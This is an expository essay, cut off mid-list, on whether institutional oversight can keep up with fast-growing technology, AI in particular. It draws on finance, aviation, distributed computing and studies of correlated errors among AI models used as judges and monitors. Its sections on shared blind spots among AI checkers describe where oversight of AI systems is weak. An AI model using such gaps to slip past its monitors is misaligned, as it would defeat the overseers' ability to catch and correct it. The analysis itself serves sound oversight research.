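# Whether Institutional Oversight Can Keep Pace with Fast-Growing Technological Capability

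## What it means for oversight to keep pace

Oversight means watching what an actor does, judging it against a standard, and making the actor change or stop when it falls short. The actor may be a bank, an airline, a software company or a single computer program. The overseer is often a government agency, but it can also be a court, an auditor, an insurer or another computer program. Lawyers and engineers have long asked whether overseers can keep doing this work when what they oversee rapidly becomes faster, larger or more capable, and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question.

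The three tasks of seeing, judging and correcting depend on one another, and an overseer can fall behind at any of them. A bank supervisor may not see losses held in a subsidiary that files no reports. If she has the full accounts, she still can't judge them properly without a rule on how much capital such a position requires. And if she knows the bank is unsound, she can't correct the problem in time when her order to close it spends two years in court. Fixing one of these failures does not fix the others, so hiring more inspectors would not supply a missing capital rule or speed up a court case.

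Oversight keeps pace when the oversight lag, the time from the first sign of a problem to a working remedy, stays short compared with the time the technology and its possible harms take to grow. Overseers who work as fast as they always have can therefore fall behind as development speeds up, because a delay that once lasted one generation of a technology may now last several.

### The pacing problem

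Legal scholars call this gap the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) reported that science and technology had sped up over recent decades while the legal and ethical mechanisms for overseeing them had slowed down. Gary Marchant, a law professor and one of the three editors, found the slowdown in every branch of government. He described legislatures as gridlocked and agency rulemaking as "ossified", administrative lawyers' term for when procedural demands and the threat of lawsuits make each new rule take years. He found courts even slower, and gave a half-joking example. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it in case it destroyed the Earth. The court declined to delay the experiment, and a spokesperson said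 that a decision on the merits could take several years.

Marchant identified two consequences. Some problems stay under rules that lawmakers wrote for an earlier version of the technology, so overseers act but apply the wrong standard. Other problems get no meaningful oversight, and nobody has the duty to look for them. In a later ASU News interview, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, he explained that regulators traditionally asked whether a product was safe and whether it worked, while newer technologies also raise questions of privacy, autonomy and human enhancement that were outside every agency's remit.

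The 2011 book covered biotechnology, nanotechnology, genetic testing and autonomous robots, among other technologies. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) applied the argument to European AI regulation and suggested that AI would now probably head the list. Wilf-Townsend's *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026) argued that courts are too slow for AI and that delay is already shaping outcomes. Some recent cases are evidence against this. A federal judge quickly blocked the US Defense Department from labeling the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk, and juries returned major verdicts against Meta and Google over their social media products. But those verdicts concerned a kind of product that people had used for well over a decade.

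The causes of the gap are less settled than its existence. Technology Liberation Front, a policy blog hostile to internet regulation, lists three: inventions that build on ever cheaper computing and combine with one another, users who adopt new tools quickly and then expect more, and governments that have become worse at adapting. It also quotes the writer Larry Downes, who mostly welcomed the gap. He argued in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally".

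Others accept that the gap exists but deny that faster lawmaking would help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers must not chase technology, no matter how fast it moves, partly because of regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. An essay in Lawfare argues that the pacing problem pushes toward two bad options, premature regulation or endless study, and that premature regulation is the more tempting and the more damaging.

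Marchant, like these critics, distrusts hurried statutes. He told ASU News that he did not want twenty-year statutes for technologies nobody yet understands, because they would be obsolete in six months. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he prefers soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and standards that set expectations without binding force. He defends it roughly as Churchill defended democracy, as a poor instrument that beats the alternatives. Whether it is safe to wait for a better statute depends on the harm that could occur in the meantime. If the harm is small and reversible, a legislature can let the first mistakes happen and then write a better rule. In the collider case, a ruling after several years would have come too late if the plaintiffs had been right.

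### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the "dilemma of control", which explains why both waiting and acting early go wrong. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as Technology Liberation Front quotes him, and by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

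The second half of the dilemma arises because people and institutions arrange their behavior around a technology once it is in use. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups also form that have an interest in keeping it. When a town builds its roads for cars, for example, the people who live along those roads have a reason to vote against restricting cars. Overseers therefore struggle to see and judge problems early on, and fail to correct them later.

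The Collingridge dilemma is more than the pacing problem, though Technology Liberation Front treats it as little more than that, with more weight on social causes and a built-in preference for control before release. A parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would have solved most of the pacing problem, but in a technology's first years it would still not know what to forbid. Faster lawmaking helps only once the technology's effects are visible. Collingridge therefore advised favoring technologies, and ways of introducing them, that are easy to correct later.

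Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging deeply with his work, and they question the notion of "control" itself. Another objection is historical. Hard technological determinism, the view that technology advances regardless of what society does, has too many counterexamples to be right, and Technology Liberation Front expects societies to adapt and "muddle through" as they have before. That is a fair reading of much of history. People did muddle through in finance, aviation and distributed computing, often after expensive failures, and the methods they arrived at can be examined.

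### Three fields that outgrew the human inspector

In finance, the main change has been speed. Traders once dealt face to face or by telephone, and an official on the exchange floor could follow much of what they did. Computer programs now place and cancel most orders on the large stock exchanges, some within millionths of a second. The same share also trades on many venues at once, so no single venue has a record of all the trading. A program with one faulty instruction can send thousands of unwanted orders before anyone notices. Programs also react to each other's orders, so a fall in price can trigger more selling and a further fall. When a large firm fails, the firms it owed money to may fail next.

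Aviation has grown in volume, and airlines now carry billions of passengers a year. Their aircraft fly on autopilot for most of the journey, and no single engineer fully understands them. Two aircraft can collide, a crew can misread what the automation is doing, and a mechanic's error can go unnoticed for months. A design fault is worse because it is built into every aircraft of the type. When a failure kills hundreds of people in public view, airlines, manufacturers and governments share an unusually strong interest in finding out why it happened.

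Distributed computing spreads one service over many networked machines, either because one machine cannot carry the load or because any single machine will eventually fail. With enough machines, something is always broken. If each fails once in three years, a service that runs on ten thousand of them loses about nine a day. The machines fail separately and often silently. A computer that gets no answer from its neighbor cannot tell whether the neighbor has failed, slowed down or been cut off by a broken cable. Two halves of a system may each keep running as if the other had stopped, and sell the same airline seat twice. The remaining machines may also take over a failed machine's work, become overloaded and fail in turn. No person can monitor all this, so software does most of the monitoring, and it can restart or disconnect a machine without a hearing or an appeal. This sets computing apart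 from the other two fields and gives it the shortest oversight lag of the three.

Growth in these fields mostly meant more of a familiar activity, done faster. Securities regulators had trouble tracking trades, but they always knew what a trade was. AI systems also become able to do new kinds of things, so overseers have to revise their standards while trying to keep up with monitoring.

### How fast AI capability is growing

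The most widely used measure of that growth comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its unit is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to carry out tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.) It then has an AI agent, a model equipped with tools so that it can work through many steps, attempt each task six times. Last, it fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form,

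P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human the time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They put the best models of the day at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 raises the horizon's yearly growth from a little over threefold to about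 tenfold.

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans 27 hours, not to how long a model works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A company also cannot necessarily hand over every job shorter than 27 hours. In a January note, METR (2026) pointed out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. A follow-up study had found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer than for software tasks.

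Individual horizon estimates are also imprecise. The same note gives the horizon of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and this possible bias remains untested. Still, the doubling time is much more certain than any single horizon, and it is the measure that matters for whether oversight can keep pace.

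However, how much harder it is to multiply the horizon by a given amount depends on where it starts. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons without this assumption, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

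The biggest reservation about the doubling time is that it may not apply to work that a program cannot score. METR's tasks mostly have checkable answers, and developers can most easily train models on that kind of work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Newer models did reach "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. These limits offer little reassurance to overseers of cybersecurity, because breaking into a computer is a task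 with a checkable answer.

METR's work shows how growth strains the first of the three tasks, seeing. One evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR does not promise to cover every notable model. In May 2026 it warned that its existing tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so it needed harder tasks to measure the best models. Its access to information is also limited. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff saw internal evidence on how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and disclosed that the redactions mattered, but outside readers still have to take much of its judgment on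 trust. METR also has no power to order a correction.

### Four mechanisms and a way of learning

Finance, aviation and computing rely on four mechanisms that AI overseers might borrow. Redundancy means having several monitors or safeguards, so that one failure does not leave a system unwatched. Independence means that those being overseen do not control their overseers and cannot stop paying them at will. Automatic detection uses a machine to compare measurements against a limit and raise an alarm or halt the activity, sometimes faster than a person could notice a problem. Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it, which gives firms a reason to look for problems before an inspector does.

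Learning from accidents connects the four. Investigators study a crash, an outage or a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not), work out which safeguard failed, and get someone to change the design or the rule. Much of what now looks like foresight in these fields began as a fix made after something went wrong.

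## Redundant monitoring and the problem of shared faults

Every monitor misses something, whether because an inspector gets tired, a sensor freezes, or a program has a bug. How much a second or third monitor helps depends mostly on whether it misses the same things as the others.

### The arithmetic of several monitors

Suppose three monitors watch the same system and each misses one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the others miss the same fault, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Three mediocre monitors can therefore be reliable when used together.

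Now suppose that a fifth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause. Perhaps one power supply feeds all three sensors, or all three inspectors learned from the same flawed manual. The shared cause makes all three miss the same fault 2 times in 100. The other misses, 8 in 100 for each monitor, remain independent. The chance of a joint miss is then about

0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205

or roughly 2 in 100. That is some twenty times worse than before, although each monitor taken alone is exactly as good. A fourth monitor of the same kind would only lower the figure to 0.0200. Removing half of the shared cause would lower it to about 0.011, even if each monitor still missed one fault in ten. Engineers call an event like the loss of that power supply a common-cause failure: one fault that disables several safeguards at once.

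Extra monitors also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent monitors raises a false alarm on 1 normal day in 100, and any one of them can stop the system, they will stop it wrongly on about 3 days in 100. Requiring two of the three to agree cuts this to about 3 days in 10,000, but a fault then gets through whenever two monitors miss it. If each monitor misses 1 fault in 10, that happens 28 times in 1,000 instead of once. A factory can usually tolerate being stopped by a false alarm, but an aircraft in flight often can't, so aircraft designers tend to require a majority of the computers to agree.

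### Machines that send conflicting reports

Voting works only if every machine counts the same votes. A faulty computer can prevent this by sending different values to different machines. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many machines a system needs to work despite such faults. They described the computers as generals camped around a city, some of whom may be traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

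Three generals cannot manage this if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 2 may be lying, in which case Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander told him to. Or the commander may be the traitor and have sent the two men different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he has to obey the commander in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

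A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants now tells the other two what the commander said, and each acts on the majority of the three values he holds. If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 3 is the traitor, Lieutenants 1 and 2 each hold two true copies of the order and one invention, and the true copies win. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on faithfully what they heard. They end up with the same three values, however inconsistent, and so reach the same decision. (When no value has a majority, they retreat.)

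In general, a system needs 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f that behave arbitrarily. The proof reduces larger groups to the case of three generals. If nine generals could cope with three traitors, then three generals could each play the parts of three of the nine and so cope with one traitor. No method lets them do that, so coping with three traitors takes at least ten generals.

Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. A lieutenant can show his colleagues the signed order itself, so they can detect a commander who has signed two different orders. Lamport and colleagues showed that with signed messages the loyal generals can reach agreement no matter how many traitors there are. Signatures can help human overseers in a similar way. If a bank tells its home supervisor one thing and a foreign supervisor another, the two can argue for weeks about who misheard. With signed filings, they can show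 each other what the bank told them and prove that its accounts differed.

The 3f + 1 rule works only if the number of faulty machines is no higher than the designers expected. Four computers running the same buggy program can all fail on the same input and agree on the wrong answer.

### Programs written separately

Aviation depends on this kind of reasoning more than most fields. Regulators want any single type of catastrophic failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can show by testing that an aircraft meets the target. Designers instead multiply the failure rates of redundant parts. If three control channels fail independently, each once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion. But if 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three, the chance rises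 to about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the target.

To avoid common causes, manufacturers build some flight computers with different hardware and different software. On the Airbus A310, two programs on two different microprocessors control the slats and flaps. The system constantly compares their outputs and disconnects if they differ by too much for too long, and the crew can then land by backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used the same idea around Gothenburg, where the signals turn red if two programs disagree. Neither system has to work out which program is right, because it has something safe to fall back on. (Boeing's 737 MAX lacked even a comparison of this kind in one critical function, which relied on a single sensor.)

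All this assumes that people who write programs separately make mistakes independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Programs had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

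Six of the programs never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 shared failures would be expected, a tenth of the actual number.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes.

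Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for shared faults that matter well beyond software. Some parts of a problem may simply be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble. Compilers and tests may also catch mistakes peculiar to one programmer but miss misconceptions that many share. If so, ordinary quality control reduces the number of faults but makes the remaining ones more likely to coincide.

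Some supporters of the method objected strongly, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The 1986 paper had covered only one small problem, and it allowed that separate versions might still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicts. The difficulty is worse in aviation, because nobody can measure the improvement at failure rates near one in a billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment can establish that versions fail independently at such rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify taking it as an axiom.

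In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, AI model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once in the million cases.

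Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who had used the same specification, did not think ambiguity had caused any of the shared faults in their experiment. The disagreement matters to overseers because a rulebook is also a specification, and inspectors who work from the same unclear rule will tend to misapply it in the same way.

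Mixing AI models makes their faults only somewhat more independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that full independence would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when one model wrote all five. Changing the programming language or the instructions made much less difference than changing the model.

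### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known recent common-cause failure came from Falcon, a safeguard sold by the security company CrowdStrike. The program runs deep inside the Windows operating system and monitors for intruders. Attackers change their methods quickly, so CrowdStrike sends out new detection rules several times a day. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates put more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

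CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got through. In February the company had introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for five months, because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. The July update was the first to put a real condition there. The program looked for a 21st value, read past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

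CrowdStrike appeared to have plenty of redundancy. The new rule type had gone through manual tests, automated tests, a stress test and several successful releases to customers. A separate tool, the Content Validator, also checked each update before release. But all the automated test cases had the same wildcard in the last field, and CrowdStrike had built the validator assuming that its software would receive 21 values, so more tests of the same sort would also have passed.

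CrowdStrike also sent the update to everyone at once. The faulty file was available for only 78 minutes, according to the times in CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024), but it took ten days to get about 99% of the affected program's installations back online. Companies' backup Windows computers were no help if they also ran Falcon.

CrowdStrike has since made the validator stricter and added a check for missing values. More importantly, it now releases updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines and pausing after each stage to check for problems. The first machines serve as monitors for the rest and can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. However, customers who receive the update last wait longer for protection against a new attack.

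### Firms that buy the same AI

Jón Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argued in a note for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that financial firms may be acquiring their own common cause of failure. Many banks buy AI systems for managing cash and risk from the same few vendors. The systems often have similar designs, and developers train them on overlapping data to pursue similar goals. Even where the vendors differ, they may update their systems at about the same time. When bad news arrives, many of these systems can reach the same conclusion almost simultaneously.

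The systems also monitor the market, so they react to each other. If one bank's system starts to sell, another's may treat the sale as confirmation that something is wrong and sell as well. This can happen without anyone colluding or breaking the law. Danielsson and Uthemann expect such systems to smooth out small fluctuations in calm times while making extreme moves more likely and more severe. They think a crisis that once took days or weeks could play out in minutes or hours.

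The AI systems in this story need not make any mistake. Selling early may be the right choice for each bank, and the harm comes from all of them selling at once. A supervisor who approved each bank's system separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

The argument describes a plausible mechanism, but nobody has yet measured how alike banks' AI systems are. Human traders also panic together, and trading programs reacted to each other in the flash crash of 2010, long before language models. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) lists the information needed, including how varied the systems are, how directly they trigger trades, and how much infrastructure they share, but its framework is also conceptual. The Systemic Risk Centre note recommends that supervisors start collecting this information, including where each bank gets its AI and how the vendor trained it.

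Supervisors can have the same problem. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, point out that if supervisors analyze the market with the same engine as the banks, they may see a weakness only after it has caused a crisis. They advise authorities to run several engines from different vendors, trained on different data. Whether that would be enough depends on how differently the engines behave, which researchers have begun to study for language models.

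### AI models that check AI models

Companies already use language models to grade other models' answers, filter training data and monitor models in use, because having people read everything would be too slow and expensive. This works only to the extent that the checker gets right what the other model gets wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against a third expected by chance. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable.

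Later work found the same pattern in other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

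A large panel of such models is therefore worth much less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and calculated the number of independent votes they were worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, n is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise n above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

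These figures need some care because Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, and some of the sentences are ambiguous. But even on sentences where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten humans were worth four to six votes.

For large groups, even the correlation between pairs can understate how often all members fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, examined the answers of 67 models to 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predict. That is a small number of problems, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them. Still, voting among models cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong.

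A vote can also reject a correct answer that some of the group gave. In the Colombian study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. An overseer might do better to examine any disagreement more closely, which would catch far more errors than a vote but also raise many more false alarms.

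With just two checkers, the chance that both accept a false claim follows from their error rates and the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts. Two independent checkers that each accept 10% would both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.3, they both accept 3.7%. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 brings this down to 2.8%, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation alone brings it down to 1.7%.

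A checker from a different developer may therefore help less than a more accurate one. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They read each model's verdicts from its text and, using simple classifiers called probes, from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Both models accepted fewer false claims when read with probes than from text (9.1% against 13.3%), but only because the probes were more accurate, since their errors overlapped at least as much.

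Shared errors also distort the grades one model gives another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. It also underrates stronger models, because it cannot recognize correct answers to questions it gets wrong. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use current models to evaluate more capable future ones. Judges also favor models similar to themselves. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more capable.

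Some shared errors can be detected without human help. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two checkers each accept both claims, they must share an error. The test fails when both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because that looks just like a correct answer. So the more consistent a checker is, the fewer of its errors this test can find.

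A different kind of check may share fewer faults with the model. Running a program on real inputs, for example, can expose a bug that every model overlooked when reading the code. Overseers can also measure the overlap directly by planting known faults and counting how many get past all the checkers. The result shows how far the true combined miss rate is from the product of the individual miss rates, which is the figure a company would like to report. This method covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. CrowdStrike's testers, for example, never thought of a rule without a wildcard in its last field.

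## Independent operators, auditors and investigators

A checker can miss a fault because he shares a blind spot with the person who made it, or notice it and keep quiet because the firm he is checking will choose next year's checker. Hiring more checkers doesn't help if that firm chooses them all.

How independent an overseer is depends mostly on five questions:

- Who appoints the overseer, and who can dismiss it?
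- Who pays, and can the payer stop at will?
- Who decides what the overseer may see and whom it may talk to?
- Who decides what it may publish?
- Who can act on what it finds?

An overseer may do well on some of these and badly on others. A company's outside accountants see its books, but the company hires and pays them. A company can't dismiss a newspaper's reporter, but it doesn't have to give her access. The US accident investigator, which is separate from the aviation regulator, can demand evidence and publish its conclusions but can't order an airline to change anything.

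### Auditors whom the polluter pays

The best evidence on how auditors are appointed and paid comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state requires many industrial plants to have a private firm measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. Plants used to choose and pay these auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when plants do neither.

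Researchers working with the regulator left about half of 473 plants under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants soon after the audits, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles of soot and dust in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they became more truthful only at the plants that did not pay them, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new rules also reduced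 their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the guaranteed fee. It also took place under a regulator that could close a plant. But *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), a companion study by the same economists, suggests that more inspections alone would have achieved less. They roughly doubled the number of official inspections at randomly chosen plants and found little change in average pollution. The regulator was already sending inspectors to the likely worst offenders, so the extra visits mostly went to plants that polluted less.

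### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, the manufacturer often employs the people who check its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so for decades it has let some of the manufacturer's staff do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to pick these people, and they reported to it. Under a newer system that applied to Boeing from 2009, Boeing picked and managed them. The FAA also delegated more of the work during the 737 MAX's development, from 28 of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

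The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some maneuvers. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Two vanes on the nose measured this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that vane gave a false high reading, the software pushed the nose down, paused after the pilots corrected it, and pushed again. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

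Boeing had justified the single sensor by assuming that pilots would recognize a fault in MCAS and counter it within seconds. The early version worked only at high speed, needed a second signal before it would act, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During development in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the second signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

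In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the MAX found that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this and failed to tell the agency. The report also described a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in this role perceived undue pressure from the company and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

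A committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was sound and that the agency should improve it rather than abandon it. The FAA's conduct after the first crash also suggests that delegation was only part of the problem. Agency staff calculated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft but let them keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

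Congress changed the law in late 2020. The FAA now approves the people Boeing nominates, and Boeing may not interfere with their work for the agency. Boeing's redesigned software compares both vanes and stays off if they disagree.

### Certificate Transparency

Engineers responsible for web security took a different approach and made the evidence public. To check that it has reached the real website of, say, a bank, a browser relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. Organizations called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Browsers trust well over a hundred authorities' signing keys, and historically any authority could vouch for any address. Extra authorities therefore added no safety, because an attacker only had to break into the weakest one.

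In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for all of Google's addresses. DigiNotar noticed in July, canceled the false certificates it could find and did not tell the public. In late August, a user in Iran asked on a Google forum why Chrome was warning him about Gmail. The browser had a built-in list of the correct keys for Google's sites. The security firm Fox-IT later found that about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate, so someone had probably been reading those users' mail. Fox-IT also found weak passwords and no antivirus software on DigiNotar's servers, although the company had passed its audits. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it went bankrupt in September.

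Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google published a remedy in 2013, Certificate Transparency. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends it to several public logs, which different organizations run.
2. Each log's server returns a signed and dated receipt, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate to the log within a set time, usually a day.
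3. The authority attaches the receipts to the certificate.
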